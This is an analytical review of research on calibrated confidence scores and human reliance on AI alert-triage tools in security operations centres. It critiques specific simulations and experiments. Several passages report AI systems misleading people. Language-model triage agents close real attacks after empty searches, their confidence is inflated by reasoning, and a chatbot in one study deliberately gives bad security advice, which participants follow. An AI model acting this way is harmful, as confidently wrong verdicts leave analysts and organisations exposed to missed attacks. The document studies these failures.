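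Webb and Hunt, who work on robots for search and rescue, aim for trust that is good enough for the task at hand, and expect the required amount to change with the mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building may run with full autonomy, whereas an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control back to a person. If trust falls short, the team can try to build or repair it, or can give people more control so that less trust is needed. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, a timely warning may lower it.

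The method also avoids surveys during a dangerous mission by relying on signs that the team produces anyway. In an experiment with 22 participants, changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements matched those of the robot they used most. A SOC has no moving robot to copy, which shows how a measure that works in one setting may be useless in another. *Designing for Trust* (2023) starts from this difficulty and uses a human-centred design process to identify trust metrics for autonomous systems in operational settings.

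Choosing measures this way makes results harder to compare, and separate measures can't be used to trigger a tool's shutdown unless someone has decided what to do when they disagree. A SOC might find that a triage tool's error rate is steady and its analysts rate it highly, but overrides have doubled since Monday. Averaging the three figures would hide that change. If they are reported separately, a supervisor can look at the overridden alerts and find out whether the tool or the analysts have started to fail on something new.

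## Simulations of confidence scores in alert triage

Mohsin and colleagues' formula needs a value for uncertainty, which could come from the confidence scores that many triage tools attach to their verdicts. If a tool labels an alert "malicious, 0.80", an analyst will probably read this as an 80% chance of an attack, but most models don't compute their scores in a way that guarantees 80% of such alerts are real. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by running models on recorded data, which can show whether the scores are reliable but not whether analysts believe them, because no analyst sees them.

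### What a calibrated score means

A score is calibrated when it matches how often the predicted event occurs, so that 80% of the alerts scored 0.80 for attack are attacks. Calibrated trust is a property of the operator, not the score. Some tools report the probability of an attack, and others report the probability that their verdict is right. If the estimated chance of an attack is 5%, the first kind of tool reports 5%, while the second closes the alert and reports 95%.

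A reliability diagram checks calibration on alerts that people have already labelled. The evaluator sorts the alerts into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and plots each bin's average score against the share of its alerts that were attacks. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the scores are too high, and points above it that they are too low. An invented tool with 1,000 alerts and only three bins might look like this:

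| Average score | Alerts | Attacks | Share of attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (alerts in bin ÷ all alerts) × |average score − share of attacks|

The weighted average here is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.095. The lowest bin holds most of the alerts and pulls the average down, although an analyst would care more about the other two bins.

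ECE also doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested a small open model that chooses among fixed answers, using synthetic cases from four kinds of work, including security incidents. The model's ECE was 0.214. Its average confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy was 0.767 (measured as agreement with another language model's answers), so it was under-confident, although its documentation treated over-confidence as the danger. The difference matters in triage because under-confidence sends analysts too many alerts, whereas over-confidence can lead a tool to close alerts about real attacks.

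A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to match log records to one of 130 attack techniques. On types of log it had not trained on, its ECE was 0.275. A baseline that gave every record the same answer, based only on how common each technique was in other data, had an ECE of 0.017. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), which concerns extracting details from threat-intelligence reports, separates calibration from consistency of output and from ranking benefit, meaning whether better answers get higher scores. The baseline is perfectly consistent but has no ranking benefit.

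### Correcting the scores

The usual corrections learn from labelled alerts that the model did not train on. Platt scaling passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses a and b so that the corrected probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and requires only that p never falls as s rises. Wherever a group of alerts contains a smaller share of attacks than the group scored just below it, the method merges the two and gives both their common share. Two groups of equal size with shares of 30% and 20%, in the wrong order, would both get 25%. For the invented tool above, isotonic regression would turn 0.10 into 0.05, 0.60 into 0.30 and 0.90 into 0.70.

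Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, so it can also fit noise in a small sample. Nandakishore compared it with temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Fitted to 1,000 decisions, temperature scaling cut ECE on new cases from 0.204 to 0.037. Isotonic regression fitted the original 1,000 best, but its log loss on new cases was 0.774, worse than the 0.703 with no correction. Log loss penalises giving the true answer a low probability.

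None of these methods reverses the order of two alerts. If an attack's raw score is lower than those of a thousand harmless alerts, its corrected score will at best equal theirs.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

Even a calibrated probability doesn't tell the analyst whether to escalate. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C_FN be the cost of closing a real attack and C_FP the cost of escalating a harmless alert, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of an attack is p, closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalating is at least as cheap when

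(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the threshold is

t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose an alert has a 0.2 probability of being an attack, and a missed attack has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, and escalating it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The analyst should escalate, even though the alert is four times as likely to be harmless as not. With these losses, the threshold for escalating is a probability of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.0909.

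Whether to close or escalate an alert depends on how well the scores are calibrated. If only 5% of the alerts scored 0.2 were attacks, closing one would have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.95 for escalating it. The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, but in a SOC with a full queue, one more false alarm can delay the discovery of a real attack.

### Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation

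Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a triage interface built around this threshold. They tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic made by UNSW, an Australian university. UNSW describes the dataset as a mixture of real normal activity and nine types of synthetic attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir used its predefined test set and treated each record, which summarises one network connection, as an alert.

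Two classifiers scored the records. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of the connection and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. Both stayed the same in all three conditions, and only the interface and the rule for escalating changed:

| Condition | What an analyst would see | Rule in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The verdict only | Escalate if the raw score is at least 0.5 |
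| Misaligned | The raw score | Escalate if the raw score is at least 0.7 |
| Aligned | A corrected score, an uncertainty label and a recommendation | Escalate if the corrected score is at least 0.0909, or if it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 |

Platt scaling corrected the logistic regression's scores and isotonic regression the random forest's. A missed attack cost 10 and a false alarm 1:

| Classifier | Condition | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
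|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the baseline, the aligned condition cut the cost about sixfold for logistic regression and fifteenfold for the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it also had the lowest cost whenever a missed attack cost 5 to 20 times as much as a false alarm. They conclude that badly presented confidence makes analysts miss attacks, and that many failures in SOCs come from the interface rather than the model.

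The simulation can't support that conclusion, because no person took part. The "over-trusting" analyst in the misaligned condition is a fixed threshold of 0.7. Any alert that passes a threshold of 0.7 also passes one of 0.5, so raising the threshold could only increase the number of missed attacks or leave it unchanged. It also isn't obvious that a higher threshold represents over-trust, since an analyst who demands a score of 0.7 before escalating could just as well distrust the tool's alarms.

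For the random forest, the misaligned condition had a lower cost than the baseline. It missed 109 more attacks, which added 1,090 to the cost, but produced 4,353 fewer false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir nevertheless describe the misaligned condition as worse than the baseline for both models.

They also credit part of the improvement to the uncertainty rule, which escalates any alert with a corrected score between 0.45 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.0909, the system already escalates all of these alerts, so the rule never changes a decision. It could do so only if the threshold were above 0.45, which would require weighting a missed attack less than about 1.2 times as heavily as a false alarm.

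It is also unclear how much calibration contributed, because the aligned condition both calibrated the scores and lowered the threshold, and no condition applied a low threshold to raw scores. Platt scaling preserves the ranking of alerts, so some lower threshold on the raw logistic regression scores would have produced the same errors as the aligned condition.

### How much harmless traffic the aligned condition escalates

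Chowdhury and Tanvir don't give the size of the test set, but UNSW says it has 82,332 records. *Intrusion Detection using Spatial-Temporal features based on Riemannian Manifold* (2021) lists 37,000 of these as normal and 45,332 as attacks. The aligned condition therefore escalated 55% of harmless traffic with logistic regression and 49% with the random forest.

Escalating every record without a model would have missed nothing and raised 37,000 false alarms, for a cost of 37,000. The aligned logistic regression had a higher cost, 43,256, while the aligned random forest had about half the cost of escalating everything.

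The raw scores also look strange. The random forest scored 4,462 records between 0.5 and 0.7, and only 109 of them (2.4%) were attacks, while 52% of the records it scored below 0.5 were attacks. Such poor scores made the baseline easy to beat, so the size of the improvement may reflect these two classifiers more than trust signals in general.

In a working SOC, escalating half of all harmless alerts would be unmanageable. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day. Analysts spend about an hour reviewing each detection, according to *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company CrowdStrike. If a SOC received 10,000 harmless alerts a day, it would falsely escalate about 4,900 to 5,500 of them, and reviewing those at that rate would occupy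 600 to 700 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The baseline escalated about a third of harmless traffic, which would also be unmanageable.

The low cost of the aligned condition also depends on how common attacks are. They make up 55% of the test part. In the full dataset, by the counts in *NBcoded* (2021), they make up about 13%, and Wei and colleagues cite research in which nearly 99% of a SOC's alerts were false. The next table applies the simulation's error rates to 10,000 alerts of which 1% are attacks, with the same costs of 10 and 1:

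| Classifier | Condition | Attacks missed | Harmless traffic escalated | Cost per 10,000 alerts, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 52% | 35% | 3,990 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 72% | 25% | 3,200 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 5% | 55% | 5,510 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 60% | 33% | 3,820 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 61% | 21% | 2,660 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 0.2% | 49% | 4,820 |

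The order has reversed, with the aligned condition now having the highest cost and the "misaligned" one the lowest, although closing all 10,000 alerts unread would cost only 1,000. The aligned condition loses its advantage over the baseline when attacks make up less than about 4% of alerts for logistic regression and about 3% for the random forest.

This is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, and it is partly unfair to the method. Calibration holds only for the mix of alerts that produced it. If a SOC calibrated the scores on its own alerts, nearly all of which are harmless, the probabilities would drop and the same threshold of 0.0909 would escalate far fewer alerts. The threshold formula is sound, but a SOC can't rely on calibration from a dataset in which most records are attacks.

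### The planned study with 40 people

Chowdhury and Tanvir also describe an experiment that would test the three interfaces with people. They plan to recruit 25 graduate-level students from Ontario Tech University as stand-ins for analysts and 15 practitioners from an outside company. Each participant would triage the same set of alerts with all three interfaces, in an order that varies between participants to balance out learning and fatigue. Participants would not be told whether their decisions were right.

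The main outcomes would be missed attacks, false alarms and their weighted cost. The experimenters would also record the time per decision and compare participants' ratings of their own confidence with their accuracy. The main comparison would be between the baseline and the aligned interface. Chowdhury and Tanvir postponed the study because they had limited resources and needed ethical approval, and no results appear to have come out since.

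The experiment would fill the simulation's largest gap, because participants could ignore the score, follow it or use it in a way that no fixed threshold captures. But the aligned interface shows a recommendation as well as a corrected score, so if participants escalate more with this interface, they may be following the recommendation. A fourth condition, with the recommendation and no score, would separate the effects of the two. The plan also has no trust questionnaire, so it would measure reliance but not the attitude behind it.

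### How well language models' confidence tracks their errors

Newer triage tools use language models, which can search for evidence and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy is improving. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two sets of alerts while catching most real attacks. But to decide which verdicts to check, an analyst also needs the model's confidence scores to be lower when it is wrong.

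The confidence a model states when asked can be poorly calibrated. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) collected models' stated confidence in the security of code, a different task from triage. Expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 0.41 and 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Changing the randomness of the models' output made little difference.

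Khanna and colleagues provide the most realistic evidence on triage. They trained a language model on detections from Windows computers that analysts in a large SOC had labelled, and found that reasoning before giving a verdict made the model's confidence scores unreliable. The model usually states its conclusion at the end of the reasoning, so it assigns the label that follows a probability near 1, whether the label is right or wrong. To correct this, they trained a second model, a calibrator, which uses the detection, the reasoning and the verdict to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. An untrained model failed in this role because its scores clustered so tightly around 0.73 that no threshold could pick out the reliable verdicts.

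The SOC's analysts said they would accept automatic closure if 98% of the closed detections were harmless. Khanna and colleagues set the calibrator's threshold to meet this target on two weeks of data, and at that threshold it would have closed 80% of harmless detections. In the following week it closed 65% of harmless detections, and only 90.8% of the detections it closed were harmless. About one closure in eleven was therefore a real threat, compared with the one in fifty the analysts had said they would accept. 98.3% of the detections closed by a simpler model, which gave a label without reasoning, were harmless, but it closed only 22% of harmless detections.

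Scores can become even less reliable when the source of the data changes. Betthauser and colleagues at Cisco trained a model to find anomalies in computer logs, a task close to intrusion detection but not the same as triage, then tested it on 115,013 sessions from a logging system it had never trained on. The model called 2,105 anomalous sessions normal with at least 90% confidence, even though its ECE of 0.021 looked excellent. Temperature scaling reduced these misses only to 1,912.

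The two findings are compatible because anomalies were rare. Betthauser and colleagues also report that a constant guess of 0.179 had an ECE of 0.149 on the same sessions, which implies that about 2.9% of them, or some 3,400, were anomalous. The model confidently missed roughly six in ten of these, but the average error stayed low because there were far more normal sessions. An analyst who checked only the low-confidence verdicts would not have seen those misses.

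A different approach is to have one model challenge another. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) first tested five common ways of organising a triage agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They used 1,247 alerts from a recorded simulation of an attack on a company network, 225 of them related to the attack. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Often the agent searched for related activity, found no records and closed the alert, as if an empty search were evidence of safety. Two designs had the agent review its own verdict, and in both the review introduced more errors than it corrected.

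AIDA splits alert triage among three agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. The second sees the evidence and the proposal but not the reasoning, and rates how strongly the evidence counts against the proposal. The third then decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. In one example, the first agent classified a series of successful email logins as an attack with 0.95 confidence. The second agent identified a reconnecting mail program as another explanation that fit the evidence, and rated its challenge 0.85. The third agent correctly closed the alert.

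The strength of the challenge was rated at least 0.8 for all 31 proposals that the third agent overturned, each of them wrong, and at most 0.2 for the 1,216 it upheld. The rating looks like a very good warning of error, but part of this pattern is built in, because the third agent saw the rating before deciding and was instructed to treat a challenge below 0.4 as near agreement. Tsegai and colleagues publish no reliability diagram or ECE for any of the three agents' scores.

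AIDA's published rates imply that 7 missed attacks and 12 false alarms remained among the upheld proposals, all with a challenge rating of 0.2 or less. The second agent had therefore flagged 31 of the 50 wrong proposals, all of them false alarms. An analyst who used the challenge rating to choose which closed alerts to reopen would have reopened none of the 7 missed attacks.

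## Experiments that measure reliance from operators' decisions

In AIDA, one language model challenged another, and no analyst had to choose between them. Experiments that record how people respond to a tool's verdicts usually ask participants for their own verdict first, then show them the tool's and let them change their mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments on advice from AI, found versions of this procedure in 20 of them. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22. Few experiments have used security tasks, and some of these have serious flaws.

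### Scoring one analyst's decisions

Suppose an analyst triages 20 alerts with a tool that is right about 14 of them and wrong about six. Every alert is either an attack or harmless, so whenever the analyst and the tool disagree, one of them is right. The invented results are:

| Analyst's first verdict | Tool's verdict | Analyst's final verdict | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 9 |
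| Wrong | Right | Right, after switching | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, after refusing to switch | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right, after refusing to switch | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong, after switching | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of the measures calculated from such records. Schemmer and colleagues devised the two appropriate-reliance ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) explains in detail. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of alerts on which the person switched to the tool's answer, counting only alerts where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share on which the person kept their own answer, counting only alerts where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong.

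| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final verdicts that match the tool's ÷ all alerts | 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 |
| Override rate | Final verdicts that reject the tool's ÷ all alerts | 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 |
| Switch rate | Switches to the tool's verdict ÷ initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 |
| Accuracy | Correct final verdicts ÷ all alerts | 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final verdicts ÷ initial disagreements (counting only those alerts) | 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 |
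| RAIR | Correct switches ÷ chances to switch correctly | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| RSR | Correct refusals ÷ chances to refuse correctly | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Decision time | Average over 17 acceptances at 40 seconds and 3 overrides at 100 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Checking of evidence | Alerts where the analyst opened the underlying log ÷ all alerts | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |

The analyst was right about 13 alerts both before and after seeing the tool's verdicts, because the advice corrected three mistakes and caused three others. Accepting every verdict would have made the analyst right about 14. The agreement rate of 0.85 doesn't show any of this. An analyst who rejected three wrong verdicts and accepted all the others would have the same agreement rate but be right about 17 alerts.

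The two ratios are useful only as a pair. Someone who always follows the tool has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would average 0.5 on both. So a sum above 1 means the person switches more readily to correct advice than to wrong advice. The invented analyst's sum is 0.85, because they switched in 60% of disagreements when the tool was right and in 75% when it was wrong.

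An older scoring method counts every accepted error as over-reliance, which would give this analyst five out of six. But in two of those five cases the analyst had made the same mistake before seeing the tool's verdict, so the advice didn't change the answer. RSR leaves these cases out, but it then depends on very few alerts. One more correct refusal would double this analyst's score to 0.50. If a participant's initial answer is never right on the alerts the tool gets wrong, the score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and the experimenter must either drop that person or make up a value.

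Decision time and checking need similarly careful interpretation. An analyst can accept a verdict quickly out of blind faith or because the alert is easy. Opening a log is better evidence of scrutiny, but only if the analyst reads it, which is one reason some researchers track gaze. Which logs the analyst opens also matters. Eight checks would suggest reasonable scrutiny if they included the three alerts where the analyst gave up a correct verdict, but not if they were all on alerts where everybody agreed.

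The two-step procedure also differs from ordinary triage, where the tool's verdict usually appears with the alert. Committing to a verdict first gives people a position to defend and makes them think before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists "cognitive forcing" (making people deliberate before they accept advice) among the few interventions that improve reliance. Operators may therefore be more careful in an experiment with this procedure than in a SOC.

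### A study of drone alerts, and where its numbers appear to come from

Judging by its design, the most direct test of reliance in a security task is *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026). The study split 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning into three equal groups. The first saw only the verdicts of a system that detects attacks on drones. The second also had a dashboard of explanations, such as which features of the network traffic and flight data had contributed most to a verdict. The third could question a language model, Llama 3.1, which drew on the same explanations and answered in prose.

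Everyone audited the same 20 alerts, and the system was wrong about six of them. Nguyen and colleagues included confident errors and hesitant correct verdicts, so participants could not simply go by machine confidence. On a questionnaire, the two groups with explanations reported almost the same trust, 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the conversational interface. Their behaviour, according to the published table, differed much more:

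| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switch rate | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

By these figures, people who talked to the language model nearly always gave up their own correct verdict when the system contradicted it, even though they reported no more trust than the dashboard group. Accepting every system verdict without checking would have scored 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The conversational group scored 0.71, which is one fifth of an alert more per person.

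However, the test statistics don't fit this experiment. Nguyen and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and calculates a number, H, that is larger when the groups' average ranks are further apart. Dividing H by the number of observations minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. For RSR, H is 38.26, so with 57 people that share would be 68%. The published means and standard deviations imply that only about 19% of the variation in the scores themselves lies between the groups, which would correspond to an H of about 10 or 11.

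A possible explanation is that the test treated each of the 1,140 decisions as a separate observation, which would inflate H because one person's decisions are not independent of each other. The standard deviations, at least, describe variation between people. If they had been calculated from single decisions, each recorded as agreeing with the system or not, the verdict-only group's would be about 0.44, but the table gives 0.17.

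A better explanation comes from an earlier paper, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which compared similar interfaces for approving loans, with 306 people in five conditions ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). All five of its H values match those in the drone table. In its columns for no explanation, a dashboard and a language-model interface, all 15 standard deviations and 13 of the 15 means also match. With 306 people in five groups, the calculation that gave an H of 10 or 11 for the drone study gives about 38 for RSR, which is what both papers report.

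Only two means differ between the papers, both for accuracy. The loan study has 0.65 for the dashboard and 0.63 for the language model, while the drone study has 0.74 and 0.71. The H statistic for accuracy is 9.09 in both papers, although changing two of the means should have changed it. The p-values also differ, but those in the drone paper are what the loan study's H values would give with three groups instead of five.

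Two separate experiments could not produce this match by chance. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan study or explain the match. Unless they explain or correct the table, it can't be used as evidence about people who review intrusion alerts. The comparison of 0.71 with 0.70 can't be used either, since the 0.71 is one of the two altered means. The trust ratings of 4.20 and 4.23 have no counterpart in the loan study's table, but there are no reliable behavioural data to compare them with.

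### What the loan study found

The loan study's results hold for loan decisions. Participants judged ten applications with an AI that was right about 70% of them. Every group did worse than the AI alone, with average accuracies from 0.62 to 0.67. In the language-model group, the agreement rate and accuracy imply that the average person rejected about 1.1 of the AI's ten verdicts, of which 0.9 were correct and only 0.2 were wrong. People with no explanations rejected about 1.7 correct verdicts and 0.9 wrong ones.

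The sum of RAIR and RSR is below 1 in every group: 0.92 without explanations, 0.79 with the dashboard and 0.59 with the language model. Taken literally, this means people switched more readily to wrong advice than to correct advice. These sums may be too low, because with only three wrong verdicts many participants probably had no chance to refuse correctly, and counting them as zero would lower the average. Everyone gave a first answer before seeing any advice, so this problem should affect all groups about equally, and the comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute values.

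In that comparison, stated trust did not match behaviour. The language-model group had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group (0.11 against 0.29), but tended to report slightly less trust, though that difference was not statistically significant. Someone who read only the questionnaires would have concluded that the dashboard was more likely to cause over-reliance. However, an exploratory analysis found that people who reported more trust also over-relied more. A questionnaire may therefore roughly identify which people over-rely more, but miss the effect of a change in design.

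Session length was also a poor guide to how often participants refused wrong advice. The average session lasted 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language model, yet the language-model group refused wrong advice the least. Participants in that group presumably spent some of the time waiting for the model to reply. This finding is more tentative than the others because the researchers added the group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan.

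### When the tool says an email is harmless

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides better evidence from security work. It reports a trial, with 167 professional analysts, of a Microsoft agent that examines emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial was mainly meant to measure productivity, but its design also allowed a clean test of reliance.

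Each analyst judged a queue of 25 real emails. The agent made no mistakes on the emails in the collection, so Bono planted two in each queue. One malicious email carried the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email carried the verdict "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. One group of analysts saw the agent's verdicts, and a control group judged emails from the same collection without them.

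| Agent's verdict | Outcome | With verdicts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", planted error | Analyst made the same error | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", planted error | Analyst made the same error | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict from the agent missed the attack 2.7 times as often as analysts who saw no verdict. The groups had 56 and 52 people, and the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The same reliance on the agent's verdict helped when it correctly called an email harmless, reducing the share of analysts who raised a false alarm from 35% to 14%.

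The analysts gave only one verdict per email, so Bono could not calculate RAIR or RSR for any individual. Random assignment allows a rough estimate for the group. If 83% of analysts would have caught the planted phishing email on their own and 54% caught it despite the false verdict, the RSR can be at most 54 ÷ 83, or 0.65. For harmless emails, the verdict corrected at least 21 of every 35 errors, a RAIR of at least 0.60. The two could add up to more than 1, which would mean that these professionals were better at telling good advice from bad than the loan study's participants. The trial also avoids the artificial first verdict of the two-step procedure.

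Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, because they accepted false ones about as often as the control group made the same mistake, with a difference of 6 percentage points. But each analyst saw only one email that the agent wrongly called malicious, and the data are compatible with anything from about 13 points fewer errors than the control group to 25 points more, so the experiment does not rule out rubber-stamping.

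Analysts with the agent also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, which Bono takes as a sign that they put their effort where it mattered. However, their queue began with the emails that the agent had flagged, while the control group's emails came in random order, so the difference may arise because people read more carefully at the start of a session. A third group had the agent's ordering without its verdicts and could help to separate the two explanations, but Bono compares times only with the control group.

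The practical recommendation is to let the agent close emails it considers harmless, as the product already does, because analysts who review them mostly agree with it. That saves a great deal of time, and Bono's figures make it hard to justify a full review of every closure. But the 54% of analysts who caught the planted attack despite the false verdict would no longer have a chance to do so. When a SOC does review closures, hiding the verdict might help, because analysts in the control group, who could not see it, caught 83% of these attacks.

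### Following advice without trusting it

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* recorded both trust ratings and actions, whereas Bono's trial did not ask analysts how much they trusted the agent. Fifteen people without professional security experience set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for three tasks and then, without warning, bad advice for two more, such as choosing passwords of three or four letters or running several antivirus programs at once.

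Participants followed bad advice in more than half of the tasks where they received it. Eight followed all of it and four followed some. Each person had two such tasks, so this would make 20 out of 30, but the paper gives the total as 16 elsewhere.

Four participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness very low but followed its advice anyway. One doubted the password advice but still followed it, combining the names of someone they knew and their pet. Another said they generally disliked AI but opened two ports in the firewall, as the chatbot had recommended. A third, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions despite reporting little confidence in them. Conversely, one participant rated the chatbot as trustworthy but ignored its advice to leave the laptop unencrypted and asked it how to encrypt the drive.

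The chatbot's directions through the Windows menus were usually accurate even when its security advice was bad, and participants tended to rate it higher when the directions worked. They could check at once whether a button was where the chatbot had said, but they had no comparable way to check whether a port was safe to open. The question about whether "the instructions" were trustworthy covered both the directions and the security advice, so a high score could be a fair opinion of the directions.

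Familiarity also affected trust. Five of six participants distrusted the advice to turn off the automatic screen lock, a step whose dangers are easy to picture, but four of six trusted the advice to install several antivirus programs, which sounds like extra protection.

Two features of the study exaggerate or blur the gap between trust and behaviour. Participants had no internet access, and the task descriptions told them to act "based on the advice" of the chatbot, so some of them may have been obeying the experimenter. The researchers also sorted ratings into "trusted" and "distrusted". When someone chose the midpoint of the scale, they used that person's comments and actions to decide between the two. For these people, the measure of trust partly depended on the behaviour it was compared with.

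Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked alone with 10 who could use any language model they liked. On one legitimate email, 18% of the unaided students and 88% of those with a model correctly said that it was not phishing. On a hard question about which defence suits which threat, several students with a model chose wrongly. Pekaric and colleagues interpret some of the results as automation bias, but they do not report whether the model's answers were right, so these students could have followed bad advice or ignored good advice. Some students chose not to consult a model on the more demanding tasks, and accuracy scores do not capture that decision about reliance.

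### Early errors and assertive wording

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) measured reliance over a sequence of alerts, whereas an experiment with a single planted error measures it only once. Participants worked in a simulated SOC, where an AI tool recommended how to prioritise each alert. The sequence included clear attacks, clearly harmless events, borderline cases and alerts on which the tool was misleading. The software logged decisions, response times and departures from the tool's advice, and participants explained their reasoning from time to time.

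Malamas and Koutras describe two main patterns. Some participants accepted more and more recommendations, decided faster and called later decisions "obvious". Others met a misleading recommendation early and stayed sceptical, and they kept verifying and overriding the tool's advice after it had become accurate. Participants' opinions changed abruptly, often after a striking failure, and then settled, rather than rising and falling steadily with the tool's performance.

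Participants also accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, and several mentioned the tool's tone when they justified their decisions. Assertive wording could temporarily persuade participants who had been sceptical. Participants moved towards automatic acceptance faster when they saw a long run of confident recommendations, and more slowly when confident and cautious ones were mixed.

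These findings are plausible and would matter a great deal in practice, because a vendor can quickly change a tool's wording. But the paper does not report the number of participants, the size of any effect or a statistical test, and its two graphs show what the authors call representative trends. Readers therefore can't tell how much an early error raised the override rate.

The design also leaves the main comparison unclear. Malamas and Koutras write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour, which would mean that everyone was shown the early error. Perhaps the "exposed" participants were those who noticed it. If so, noticing it may not have caused their scepticism, because people who know enough to spot an early mistake would probably spot later ones and override the tool more often anyway. An experiment could settle this by randomly giving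 half the participants the misleading alert at the start and the other half the same alert near the end.

The comparison between wordings has the same problem. If everyone saw a given alert with the same wording, the assertive phrases may have appeared on clearer alerts. Showing both versions of each alert, to different people, would rule this out.

### Pay, blame, workload and skill

Pay can change reliance without changing trust. In Bono's trial, analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one point for identifying a harmless one. They learned in advance that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct. Before opening the email, an analyst could expect 0.95 points from agreeing with such a verdict and 0.20 points (0.05 × 4) from rejecting it. Speed also counted towards pay. Accepting the verdict after a brief look was therefore a sensible way to earn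 money, whatever the analyst thought of the agent. If catching an attack the agent had missed had earned 40 points, the same analysts might have read every email more carefully.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a similar effect outside security. People over-rely less when a mistake would hurt them, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when little is at stake, such as judging the mood of a tweet. Mistakes with laboratory alerts also have little personal consequence for participants, and Malamas and Koutras acknowledge that their simulation left out organisational pressure and real consequences.

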